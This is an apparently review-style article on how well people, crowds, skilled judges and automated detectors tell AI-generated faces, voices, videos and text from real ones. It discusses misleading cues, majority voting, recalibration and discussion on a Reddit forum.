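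*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. The plausible range, from 48.9% to 62.1%, includes chance. The separate ranges for audio, images, text and video also include chance, so it is impossible to say which is easiest. The average itself deserves little trust, because a second calculation in the same analysis, based on odds ratios, gives a detection rate of only 39%.

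Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, looked only at still faces. Across 36 studies with 13,197 people, average accuracy was 56.1%, reliably above chance. Participants recognised real faces better than fake ones, and results again varied widely between studies. Attempts to improve detection raised average accuracy to 62.2% in this analysis and to 65.1% in Diel and colleagues' analysis, where they included training with feedback and help from AI tools.

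For text, careful comparisons support the claim that accuracy falls as quality rises, until accuracy reaches chance. For images, the claim is only partly right. ChatGPT's faces fooled far more people than Firefly's did, but so did the much older faces from StyleGAN2. Several of the tests published in 2025 and 2026 used generators that were already a year or two old, so their figures may well overstate how accurately people can spot the output of current ones.

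### Cues that point the wrong way

Scores below 50% need a separate explanation. A lean towards "real" is not enough, because calling everything real would still score 50% in a balanced test. In terms of *H* and *F*, the rates at which people flag fakes and real items, accuracy in such a test is

½ [*H* + (1 − *F*)]

This is below one half only when *F* is larger than *H*, which means people flag real items more often than fakes. Miller and colleagues' participants flagged 34% of the AI faces and 49% of the real ones. For ChatGPT's faces, the figures were 20% and 38%. Reversing every answer would have given accuracies of about 57% and 59%, so the participants had noticed a difference between AI and real faces but misread what it meant.

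Miller and colleagues offer an explanation from the psychology of face recognition. Psychologists picture faces as points in a space, with the average face at the centre and more distinctive faces further out. A generator learns the most common features of its training photographs, so its faces may sit unusually close to the centre. Average faces look familiar and attractive but are hard to remember, and people seem to take that familiarity as a sign that a face is real. In a second experiment, with 610 participants, the researchers found that people misread qualities including proportions, familiarity and memorability. A computer program could use the same kinds of qualities to tell AI faces from human ones with high accuracy.

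This could also explain why people did better with Firefly. Ivory and colleagues' participants rated its faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the reverse of what Miller and colleagues proposed for StyleGAN2. A habit of trusting ordinary-looking faces would then mislead people about StyleGAN2 faces but help them with Firefly faces. This is probably only part of the explanation, because when Ivory and colleagues used face-recognition software to measure how clearly each face stood apart from the opposite category, the measurements did not predict which faces people got right.

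Participants who paid more attention to inflection were more likely to call a voice real, but no more likely to be right. Those who listened for breathing were slightly more accurate. For faces, the useful cue was how smooth the skin looked.

Fluency is the most common reason people mistake machine text for human writing. Many of the workers who read GPT-3's writing expected machines to write badly, and one explained that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Workers judged almost two thirds of all the texts to be human. But some took formal writing, spelling mistakes or clarity as signs of a human writer, while others took the same features as signs of a machine. Contradictory theories like these tend to cancel out and leave accuracy near chance. If most people share the same wrong theory, as they seem to with average-looking faces, accuracy drops below chance.

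People can also mistake real items for machine-made ones because they know what older machine output looks like. The three pictures that fooled the most players in Microsoft's game were all real photographs. Only 12.6% of players recognised the hardest one as real. It shows American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose blades look still because the photo was taken with a fast shutter. Roca and colleagues think players associated AI with polished, dramatic, studio-like pictures. A player who made that association would suspect a striking photograph and accept an AI image that looked like an amateur snapshot.

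People's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, the people who made the most mistakes about AI faces were the most confident. Ivory and colleagues' participants had some sense of when they were right about faces, but almost none about voices. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests this is because people remember the fakes they caught but usually don't notice the ones that fooled them. If so, everyday experience would make people more confident but no more accurate.

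Experiments may also make people more suspicious than they are in ordinary life, because the instructions tell them to expect fakes. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) analysed the first ten answers of 15,205 people, who began by calling 63% of images fake. That tendency weakened after only a few images. Someone scrolling through a news feed gets no such warning and probably misses more fakes.

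### Signals that most people do not use

An experiment by Ippolito and colleagues already gave a reason to doubt that near-chance accuracy means machine-made work no longer contains anything to detect. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and developers choose how the next word is picked. Allowing only the most likely words avoids strange choices that readers would notice, but it also makes common words far too frequent. The researchers compared three ways of picking words with the same version of GPT-2, testing both students and a classifier, a program they had trained to recognise machine text.

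| Words the model could choose from | Students' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 likeliest | 64% | 88% |
| The likeliest, up to 96% of the total probability | 77% | 81% |
| Any word | 71% | 79% |

The program was best at identifying the machine-made text that people found hardest to spot. The student samples were small, and the gap between 77% and 71% could be noise. But the first row shows that a change that makes text read better can also leave a stronger statistical trace. People notice nonsense and contradictions much more easily than a slight excess of common words.

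When the classifier was trained on text whose words were each chosen from the 40 likeliest options, it did worse than guessing on text whose words were chosen from the full list. A detector would be of little use as quality rises if it failed whenever the generator changed.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) show in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that general-purpose AI models have largely overcome this problem for prose. They gave each model one document at a time, with no examples or internet access, and asked who had written it. On documents from 24 collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. The model therefore has a very high *d′*, the measure introduced in an earlier section, and is cautious about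 labelling a text AI-written, while most human judges have a *d′* close to zero.

The improvement has been recent and fast. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 identified who had written the prose with 55% accuracy, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in 2026. When a text came from an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, the best detectors could usually tell which company's model had written it. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the results, since accuracy stayed high on stories published after the models' training data ended.

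Mixed authorship is harder to identify. When a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the prose as AI-written 81% of the time. Misleading cues also affect machines. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. Its accuracy on AI prose built from human ideas fell from 80% to 35% when it used this argument.

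A person could look for some of the signals. The models' explanations often mention hedged claims as a sign of AI prose, and openly stated themes and morals as a sign that an AI supplied the ideas. Precise technical detail suggests that the ideas came from a person. GPT-3's readers concentrated instead on spelling and grammar. Desai and colleagues did not give the same documents to human judges, so their study doesn't show how much a list of such cues would help. A few people detect machine-made work well, but the evidence on ordinary readers suggests that most either don't notice these signals or don't know whether they indicate a person or a machine.

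## Does pooling votes recover the fakes that individuals miss?

Low individual scores don't show how well a crowd would do, because people may be missing the same fakes or different ones. To find out, many people must judge the same items independently.

### Crowds that beat their members

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, tested 15,016 people in two online experiments. In the second, people watched ten-second videos of unknown actors and moved a slider between "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" and 100% confidence that it was. Half of the 50 main videos were deepfakes, and participants knew this. The researchers averaged the answers to each video, and the side of the slider on which the average fell was the crowd's verdict.

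People recruited through Prolific were right 66% of the time individually and 76% as a crowd. Among visitors who had found the website on their own, pooling raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, and among those who judged at least ten videos, from 72% to 86%. The best deepfake detector of the time, which had beaten 2,115 other entries in a contest, got 80% of the same videos right. Its accuracy was only 65% on the contest's full test set of 4,000 videos, so this sample was easier for the program and may have been easier for people too.

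About a thousand visitors judged each video, so adding more should barely change the crowd's 80% accuracy. If all the videos had been equally hard, the pooled judgment of a thousand people who were each right 69% of the time would almost never have been wrong. Instead, the crowd got about ten of the 50 videos wrong.

Part of the remaining error came from a bias towards answering "real". Individual recruits recognised 75% of the real videos but only 57% of the deepfakes. As a crowd, they ranked the videos much better than they classified them. In about 94% of pairs of one deepfake and one real video, their average rating marked the deepfake as more likely to be fake. Under the standard bell-curve model, a ranking that good allows about 86% accuracy with the best cutoff, but the crowd got 76% with the cutoff in the middle of the slider.

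Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found larger gains with far fewer judges. They used two sets of videos, each half fake. One came from YouTube, and the other from people who filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee. The researchers made the fakes in the home set by swapping faces with publicly available software. For each set, 100 Prolific workers each rated 60 videos, or about six ratings per video. Individuals were right 74% of the time on the YouTube set and 78% on the home videos. Averaging the ratings, with more weight for people who had done well on other videos, raised accuracy to 89% and 93%.

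Those figures almost exactly match what Condorcet's formula gives for five independent judges facing equally hard items. The match is partly luck, since the researchers averaged weighted ratings instead of counting votes, but it suggests that few of these fakes fooled most viewers. The crowd was still confidently wrong on 27 videos, 22 of which were deepfakes it had taken for real.

Pooling could help because it uses more answers, or because the answers come from different people. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, separated the two by having participants rate the same real and synthetic faces twice, on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaging ratings across people improved detection, and more so in larger groups, while averaging one person's two ratings barely helped. Someone who trusts a face because it looks familiar will probably trust it the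 second time too, whereas another person may look at a different feature.

*Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports a similar pattern for face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Combining three answers from one person raised accuracy by 2.6%, and combining different people's answers raised it by 8.1%.

The evidence that pooling helps people spot synthetic faces is mixed. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI generated faces*, pooling ordinary participants' answers produced no improvement, but it did help people with exceptional face-recognition ability.

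### How a vote can hide fakes

Soprano and colleagues found that voting can make misses more common. They used two sets of 48 clips, with shorter clips from AV-Deepfake1M and longer ones from the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). Each set contained 12 real clips, 12 with altered sound, 12 with altered pictures and 12 with both. Each worker judged four clips, and ten workers judged each clip, for 960 judgments in all.

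| | One worker | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M: altered clips missed | 54.7% | 72.2% |
| AV-Deepfake1M: false alarms | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| TMC: altered clips missed | 36.7% | 44.4% |
| TMC: false alarms | 22.5% | 8.3% |

Workers flagged real clips less than a quarter of the time, so voting removed most of the false alarms. The remaining 8.3% is one real clip out of 12 in each set, so it is a rough figure. But workers also flagged the altered AV-Deepfake1M clips less than half of the time, so voting made detection worse in that set. A typical altered clip there got four or five flags out of ten, and it needed six for the vote to label it fake.

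The majority vote was somewhat better than individual workers at telling altered clips from real ones, but much more reluctant to call a clip altered. On AV-Deepfake1M, the workers' *d′*, the signal detection measure of how well they told the two apart, was about 0.6, and their lean towards "real", *c*, was about 0.4. The majority vote, treated as a single judge, had a *d′* of 0.8 and a *c* of 1.0. On TMC, *d′* rose from 1.1 to 1.5 and *c* from 0.2 to 0.6.

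Ten workers can split evenly, and Soprano and colleagues counted a tie as "authentic". As a rough estimate, if each worker had the same 45.3% chance of flagging every altered AV-Deepfake1M clip, about 24% of these clips would end in a tie. Counting ties as authentic would give a miss rate of 73%, very close to the real one. Breaking ties with a coin toss would give 61%, and counting them as altered would give 50%. A panel of nine, which can't tie, would also miss 61%, so adding a tenth worker could make the crowd worse at catching fakes when ties count as authentic.

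For TMC, the majority missed 44.4% of altered clips, which the tie rule can't explain. Individual workers flagged altered clips 63.3% of the time, so if all those clips had been equally hard, the majority would have missed 29% of them, even with ties counted as authentic. Some clips must have been much harder than others. Workers mistook 23.3% of the clips with altered pictures and 28.3% of those with altered sound for authentic, but 58.3% of those with both. Perhaps viewers have less to notice when a new voice and new lip movements match each other. Adding workers would have helped with most clips that had only the picture or the sound altered, but would have made the majority more likely to miss many of those with both altered.

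Some of the shared errors may have come from the task itself. The instructions did not tell workers to turn on their sound before the first clip, so some may have started with it muted. Pooling votes from people who watched without sound would not reveal an altered voice.

On AV-Deepfake1M, the majority vote was right on 43.8% of clips, compared with about 53% for a single worker, partly because voting helped mostly on real clips, which were only a quarter of the total. If the error rates stayed the same but only one clip in ten were altered, a single worker would be right 74% of the time and the majority 85%, even though the majority would still miss 72% of the fakes. It might miss even more in practice, because people are less likely to flag clips when fakes are rare.

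That effect of rarity can be enough to make pooling harmful. In the blood-cell experiment, Epping and colleagues also combined the students' answers into groups of three, five and seven. When one in ten cells was cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate rose with each increase in group size. When a quarter or half of the cells were cancerous, the miss rate fell as groups grew, because individual students missed fewer than half of the cancerous cells. All the pictures came from the same collection.

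Voting amplifies a tendency to answer "fake" in the same way. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) analyses comments on a Reddit forum where people discuss whether pictures and videos are AI-made. Individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time, with more false alarms than misses. On the 20 posts with three such comments, the majority was right in only 45% of cases, and 9 of its 11 errors were real items called AI. On posts with more than four, it was right 85% of the time. Those busier posts may have been easier, and commenters can read one another's comments, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crowd size.

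### Do weighting and recalibration help?

The votes on altered clips contained more information than the majority rule used. Thirty-five of the 36 altered clips from AV-Deepfake1M and all 36 from TMC received a flag from at least one worker. But a single flag doesn't reliably distinguish altered clips from real ones, because if each worker has a 22.5% chance of flagging a real clip, ten workers will raise at least one flag on 92% of real clips.

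A cutoff in between would do better. If all clips of the same kind were equally hard, requiring four flags instead of six would catch about 74% of the altered AV-Deepfake1M clips instead of 27%, but false alarms would rise from about 1% to 17%. The clips varied in difficulty, so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

Soprano and colleagues tried giving better workers more influence using Dempster–Shafer aggregation, which treats each answer as evidence for "authentic" or "altered" and assigns the rest of its weight to uncertainty. A worker's weight depended on how many of their other clips they had judged correctly, and workers who did no better than chance had zero weight.

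| | Majority vote | Dempster–Shafer |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M: altered clips missed | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| AV-Deepfake1M: false alarms | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| TMC: altered clips missed | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| TMC: false alarms | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Overall accuracy rose slightly in both sets, to 45.8% and 70.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. The weighted crowd of ten did worse than the average single worker on both misses and false alarms in AV-Deepfake1M, but better on both in TMC.

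The weights may have reflected a worker's tendency to call clips altered as much as skill at telling them apart. Each worker was scored on only three other clips, and three quarters of all the clips were altered. A worker who called everything altered would get about 75% right and count as reliable, while one who called everything authentic would usually get no weight. That would explain why the table shows fewer misses and more false alarms. Postiglione and colleagues scored each person on 59 other videos from a pool that was half fake, so their weights should measure skill much better.

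Even good weights can't help much if most people mistake signs of a fake for signs of a real image. In *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Hegeman and Trueblood tested several ways of combining judgments of StyleGAN2 faces, which people take for real more often than they do actual photographs. They used Miller and colleagues' data and a new experiment in which 147 Mechanical Turk workers gave the probability that each face was AI-made. The simple average failed, while giving more weight to the more accurate judges, or keeping only the best few, helped somewhat. The method that worked was to correct each judge's systematic error before averaging.

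To correct the ratings, Hegeman and Trueblood set aside 32 faces with known answers, half of them real, ranging from easy to hard. They fitted a curve relating each judge's ratings of these faces to the truth, then used it to convert that judge's ratings of the other 768 faces into new probabilities. If only half of the faces a judge rates "90% likely to be fake" are fake, that rating is corrected to 50%. If a judge's curve slopes downwards, a higher rating from that judge counts as evidence that a face is real.

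That matters for people like Miller and colleagues' participants, who flagged real faces as fake more often than AI ones. If a judge with their average rates sees equal numbers of real and AI faces, a face the judge calls "fake" has a 41% chance of being fake, and a face the judge calls "real" has a 56% chance. The correction therefore treats a "real" vote as weak evidence that the face is fake, and averaging many such votes can produce a good verdict. Weighting by accuracy only reduces the judge's influence, so each vote still counts slightly toward the wrong answer on average.

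A correction that reverses people's answers can lower accuracy when the generator changes. People were right about 65% of the time on faces from Adobe's Firefly, so applying the StyleGAN2 reversal to their answers would cut accuracy to about 35%. A social media feed contains pictures from many generators, and the right correction for one can be wrong for another. Hegeman and Trueblood note that performance can depend on how uniform the items are in difficulty.

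If anyone can use a generator, researchers can easily make new test items with it, mix them with old photographs, and fit the curves again. They can't do this for a private tool whose output nobody has identified yet.

Epping and colleagues measured the effect of recalibration when targets are rare. They ran contests with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes. One in five of the unlabelled blood cells was cancerous. A third of the images each user saw were practice images with known answers, and users got feedback on these. When one in five practice images also showed a cancerous cell, groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed fewer.

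The correction formula had two adjustable numbers, α and β, fitted on the images with known answers:

ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = α ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + β

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* is the corrected one. β shifts every answer up or down to remove a consistent bias toward one answer, and α makes answers more or less extreme. Correcting each user separately and then averaging gave a miss rate of about 55%, roughly twice that of simple yes-or-no voting. Applying the formula again to the group's average reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

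The first correction backfired because sensible people give cautious estimates when targets are rare. Someone who raises their estimate of the probability of cancer from 20% to 40% after looking at a cell has seen evidence of cancer but still answers below 50%. If two people do this independently, the probability given their combined evidence is 64%, yet their average is still 40%. The second correction uses the known images, which show that a group average of 40% often means cancer. Hegeman and Trueblood did not need this step, probably because half of their faces were fake.

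A smaller change was to make half of the practice images cancerous and leave the rest of the stream alone. Users then missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, so a company can change how readily its checkers flag images by changing the mix of practice examples. This method also requires practice images with known answers.

In their second experiment, Kramer and Cartledge also asked participants to estimate how many others would agree with them. They used these estimates to find the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than participants predicted. Majority vote was best for small crowds, but the surprisingly popular answer was best for larger ones and also beat weighting votes by confidence. It probably did worse in small crowds because a gap between the actual and predicted votes is hard to detect with few people.

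The rule doesn't help with every task involving faces. Kramer and Javorková (2025) found that it reduced accuracy considerably on three face-matching tests, where the plain majority did best and weighting votes by confidence added nothing. The rule helps by overturning majorities, so it lowers accuracy when the majority is usually right.

Another way to reduce the effect of a lean is to show people a real item and a fake one together and ask which is fake. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played speech clips in English or Mandarin to 529 listeners, who were right 70% of the time with single clips and 86% with real and fake versions of the same sentence. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, people saw each deepfake beside its original. At least half of them chose correctly on 53 of the 56 pairs, so a majority vote would have been right on about 95%. But someone who has the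 original recording rarely needs a crowd to identify the fake.

### Which items do most judges get right?

To make the video experiments easier to compare, this table adjusts Soprano and colleagues' figures to an even mix of real and fake items, which the other experiments already had.

| Videos | Judges per video | One judge right | Crowd right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postiglione and colleagues, home videos | About 6 | 78% | 93% |
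| Postiglione and colleagues, YouTube | About 6 | 74% | 89% |
| Groh and colleagues, website visitors | About 1,000 | 69% | 80% |
| Groh and colleagues, recruits | About 85 | 66% | 76% |
| Soprano and colleagues, TMC | 10 | 70% | 74% |
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 10 | 61% | 60% |

The number of judges explains very little of the gain from pooling. Pooling six people's votes per video gained 15 percentage points, and pooling a thousand gained 11. The gain depends more on how many videos the majority judged correctly. For Postiglione and colleagues' videos, the majority was probably right on around nine in ten. Groh and colleagues' visitors as a crowd got about 40 of 50 right. On AV-Deepfake1M, the majority correctly judged 11 of the 12 real clips but only 10 of the 36 altered ones.

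Individual accuracy is an imperfect guide to this share. On an even mix, workers judging TMC would have been right slightly more often than Groh and colleagues' recruits, yet voting would have gained them 4 points instead of 10. Some of that difference comes from the method. Groh and colleagues averaged confidence, so a few very sure people could outweigh a larger number of nearly undecided ones, and they did not count every tie as "authentic". But the TMC crowd also faced clips with both sound and picture altered, which workers judged real more often than not.

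Soprano and colleagues' two sets make the best comparison because the instructions, pay, number of votes and recruitment website were the same for both. Majority vote caught 20 of the 36 altered clips in one set and 10 of 36 in the other. The researchers did not deliberately vary quality, and the clips also differed in length and source, so better fakes may not explain the difference. Still, a crowd's record on one collection is weak evidence of how many fakes it will catch in the next. The false alarm rate was the same in both sets, so a company that tested its crowd only on real videos would have seen no difference.

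## What makes some crowds better at this than others?

Most of the crowds described so far consisted of whoever signed up, with each member working alone and judging items from what they could see, hear or read in them. The share of items that most of the crowd gets right sets the large-crowd limit. Better judges can raise that share, and so can letting judges talk to one another and look things up.

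### People who write with language models

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first tested five freelancers from Upwork. Each read 60 articles in the style of newspapers and popular magazines. Journalists wrote 30 of them, and GPT-4o wrote the other 30 from the same titles and subtitles. The freelancers judged whether a human or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence and explained their reasons in a paragraph. Nobody told them which judgments were wrong.

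Four of the five had never used language models or had used them only for tasks other than writing. On average they flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, yet they were nearly as confident as better judges. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers found four more people like that, and this new panel of five judged another four batches of 60 articles. Over all 300 articles, the panel's majority vote made one mistake, failing to flag an AI article.

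| Source of the AI articles | Caught by one panel member, on average | Caught by the weakest member | Caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to sound human | 74% | 0% | 100% |

During the study, OpenAI released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers. For the last batch, the researchers paid the panel members to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook.

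The table shows the crowd holding steady as quality rises and individual accuracy falls. This was possible because nearly all of the fall came from one panel member, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. o1-pro used plenty of both. The other four members still caught between 87% and 100% of the last batch. A crowd's vote evidently stays much more accurate when one member is completely fooled than when everyone is fooled a little more often. If the four members' misses were independent, a vote that included the fifth member's constant answer of "human" would miss about one article in 30. If all five had instead caught 74% each, the vote would have missed about three in 30.

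The panel's members looked for different things. One noticed that the experts quoted in AI articles tended to have the same names, and the researchers confirmed that an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third checked whether the details served any purpose. Of all the explanations, 53% mentioned vocabulary and 36% sentence structure. The four weaker freelancers also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the panel knew which words the models overused. The weaker freelancers also took run-on sentences as a sign of AI, although people write more of them than the models do.

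Only 7% of the explanations mentioned factual accuracy, and Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate. An editor can recognise machine-written text by its frequent use of "testament" without knowing whether the article's figures are right. The panel is therefore strong evidence about how well people detect machine authorship, but almost no evidence about how well they detect errors.

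All of these models date from 2024. In a 2026 study, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, two raters read paid online workers' survey answers and suspected that a language model had written 17.9% of them. The paper attributes the raters' high success mostly to the workers making no effort to hide what they were doing, and suggests that it may not last. Newer text still contains traces that automated detectors can find. In Russell and colleagues' test, a version of the commercial detector Pangram was the only program to match the panel. Desai and colleagues found in late 2026 that a later version, Pangram 4.1, caught 97% of AI texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Neither study tested human readers like Russell's panel on the models of 2026. Pangram's makers can retrain it on each new model, and readers would have to do something similar. One panel member who had never used Claude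 caught only 80% of its articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch.

### People who are good with faces

Super-recognisers are people who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ability helps with faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator whose faces Miller and colleagues' participants often mistook for real ones. Some participants first had about five minutes of training, which covered visible glitches, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly, and ended with ten practice faces with feedback.

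| Group | AI faces caught | Sensitivity, *d′* | Lean towards "real", *c* | Correct choice from a real and AI pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |

(Ordinary people here means workers recruited through Prolific. Different people took the tests with and without training, and the tests with single faces and pairs.)

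Training made both groups catch many more fakes, but only the trained super-recognisers could tell AI faces from real ones. The trained ordinary people chose the AI face from a pair 48% of the time, which is close to chance, rather than below it, so a majority vote among them would have been almost useless. For a crowd, their training may even be a step back, because untrained ordinary people chose the AI face 42% of the time, and someone who knew to reverse their choices would have been right 58% of the time.

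The training also depends on glitches that better generators may not leave, so Gray and colleagues expect its effect to shrink. They cite earlier work on morphed passport-style photos, where training helped only when the pictures contained obvious faults. Training on glitches helped super-recognisers about as much as it helped everyone else, which suggests that their advantage does not depend on glitches.

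*Too good to be true*, by Dunn, White and colleagues, identifies a likely source of that advantage. The researchers showed 200 White faces, half of them AI-made, to 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated people with somewhat above-average ability. The super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%. AI faces are unusually average, and the super-recognisers tended to judge overly average faces to be artificial. The comparison group relied more on age, assuming that older-looking faces were real.

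The gain PsyPost reported from pooling super-recognisers' answers came from groups of eight. Condorcet's formula roughly predicts both that gain and the lack of one in the comparison group. If eight independent judges are each right 57.3% of the time on every face, and a coin toss settles ties, their majority is right about 66% of the time. Eight judges who are each right 50.7% of the time reach about 51.5%, a gain too small to notice in an experiment of this size. Pooling amplifies existing skill, and the comparison group had almost none. The super-recognisers were also more often right when they felt sure, so weighting their votes by confidence could help. Weighting would not have helped the comparison group, whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

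This kind of talent already shows limits. An earlier version of Dunn and colleagues' study found that super-recognisers performed above chance on StyleGAN2 faces, while Gray and colleagues found that untrained super-recognisers performed at chance on StyleGAN3 faces. The people and pictures differed, but the results are what we would expect if better generators reduce a modest advantage.

### Finding the good judges

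Whether these people count as non-experts depends on the claim being made. Neither Russell's panel nor the untrained super-recognisers had been trained to spot machine-made work, so in that sense both groups were non-experts. But Russell's panel consisted mostly of professional editors and writers who had passed an exam, and Gray's super-recognisers had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three separate tests. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 would do that well on a single test. Their success shows that some people without formal training can do the job, but it is weak evidence of how well five people recruited without screening would do.

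Choosing such people is more efficient than recruiting a bigger crowd in the hope of including them. Suppose one person in ten is right 93% of the time and everyone else guesses at random between two answers. The average voter is then right 54.3% of the time, and it takes around 370 voters for the majority to be right 95% of the time. A majority vote among five of the good judges would be right more often. If the other nine tenths share a mistake, the majority will be wrong however large the crowd is. Ordinary people flagged StyleGAN3 faces 31% of the time, so more than a quarter of the crowd would have to be flawless judges for a majority to flag a typical face.

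Origin detection has a great advantage here because test items are easy to make. Anyone can ask a model for 30 new articles and mix them with 30 that people published before language models existed. According to the appendix to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more freelancers who often used language models and had edited their output. They gave them five articles that most of the original freelancers had got wrong. Five of the ten passed by getting at least four right, and four of those then got at least 90% of the full batch of 60 right. The longer test matters because someone guessing at random would pass the short one 19% of the time. Since the researchers used this first batch to choose the panel, the panel's results on it partly reflect that selection, but the 240 later articles were new to everyone.

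Without test items, an organiser has to rely on weaker signs, such as experience with language models. Six of those ten experienced editors did not meet the standard, however, and one of the original freelancers who did badly used several chatbots daily for work in finance. Knowing the subject seems to help even less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* includes studies in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, and a group of spine surgeons could not tell which application essays a machine had written. Loth and colleagues found that people who reported more expertise were more accurate about news fragments (a correlation of 0.35), whereas political orientation made no difference. But nearly all of those fragments were machine-written, so the self-described experts may just have been more inclined to answer "machine". Even for faces,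 where the screening test is closer to the task, UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that some ordinary participants beat the super-recognisers.

Agreement with the rest of the group is another possible sign of a good judge, and it works well once a panel is good. Russell's fifth member disagreed with the majority on every AI article in the last batch, so someone without an answer key could have spotted the problem. In an ordinary crowd looking at StyleGAN3 faces, removing the people who disagree with the majority would remove the best judges. Checking agreement is therefore sensible for monitoring a panel that has already passed a test, but risky for assembling one.

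The written reasons may be more useful than either. When judges have to give reasons that others can check, a good judge can persuade the rest without a record of past success. For example, anyone can count how often the name Emily appears, but "the quotes feel fake" is hard to assess.

### What discussion adds on r/RealOrAI

r/RealOrAI is the Reddit forum whose comments showed how voting can amplify a tendency to answer "fake". Anyone there who says that an item is AI must explain why. Some posters already know the answer and are challenging the others. They send it privately to a program, which waits 12 hours before publishing the answer alongside a score for how strongly the commenters believed that the item was AI.

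In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, Tuğrulcan Elmas (May 2026) analysed roughly a year of these posts. He had the true answer and the community's score for 285 of them. The community's overall verdict was right on 72.3% of those, while always answering "real" would have been right on 58%. The community wrongly judged 55 of the 166 real items to be AI-generated and missed 24 of the 119 AI items.

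The forum's members missed 20% of the AI items and wrongly flagged a third of the real ones. Soprano and colleagues' paid workers showed the opposite tendency, as their majority vote missed many altered clips but rarely flagged a real one. The forum's trade-off is reasonable when AI and real items are about equally common and a false alarm causes only some embarrassment, but it would be a poor one on an ordinary news feed. If one item in ten were AI-made and the error rates stayed the same, only about a fifth of the forum's "AI" verdicts would be correct.

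The forum also grew more suspicious, as its odds of calling a real item AI rose by about 16% a month, which is unlikely to be chance. Its accuracy on AI items rose at a similar rate, but that increase fell just short of statistical significance. The two trends roughly cancelled out and overall accuracy did not change significantly, so the results do not support the statement in the paper's introduction that accuracy declined. This suggests that members leaned increasingly towards answering "AI", with little change in their ability to tell AI items from real ones (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms). Better generators could have caused this by making members distrust everything, but so could a change in who was posting or in how tricky their real pictures were.

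The forum's 72% is well above the 62% that individuals scored in Microsoft's image game, and Elmas suggests that discussion may be part of the reason. The comparison is loose because the forum's members chose to be there, the items were different, and only about 37% of the challengers sent in the answer, perhaps mostly those who were sure of it.

Discussion can spread a discovery in a way that private voting cannot. Suppose that 20 people look at a striking photograph and one of them finds the original on a news agency's website. That person has only one vote in 20 if everyone votes privately, but in a discussion the other 19 can follow the link. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people saw only each other's numbers and had no way to tell a good estimate from a bad one. This difference suggests collecting private votes first, then letting people share evidence, then having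 them vote again. Experiments on debate, in which judges sometimes confer, are also relevant.

Elmas gives some evidence that the forum works like this. He used language models to sort 10,745 comments by the kind of reason they gave. About 70% pointed to a visible or audible detail, such as an odd hand, and only 3.9% reported checking where the item came from, for example with a reverse image search. In February 2026, the forum's program began summarizing each discussion, and 20.6% of those summaries included source checks. Elmas concludes that discussion filters out weak reasons and amplifies strong ones.

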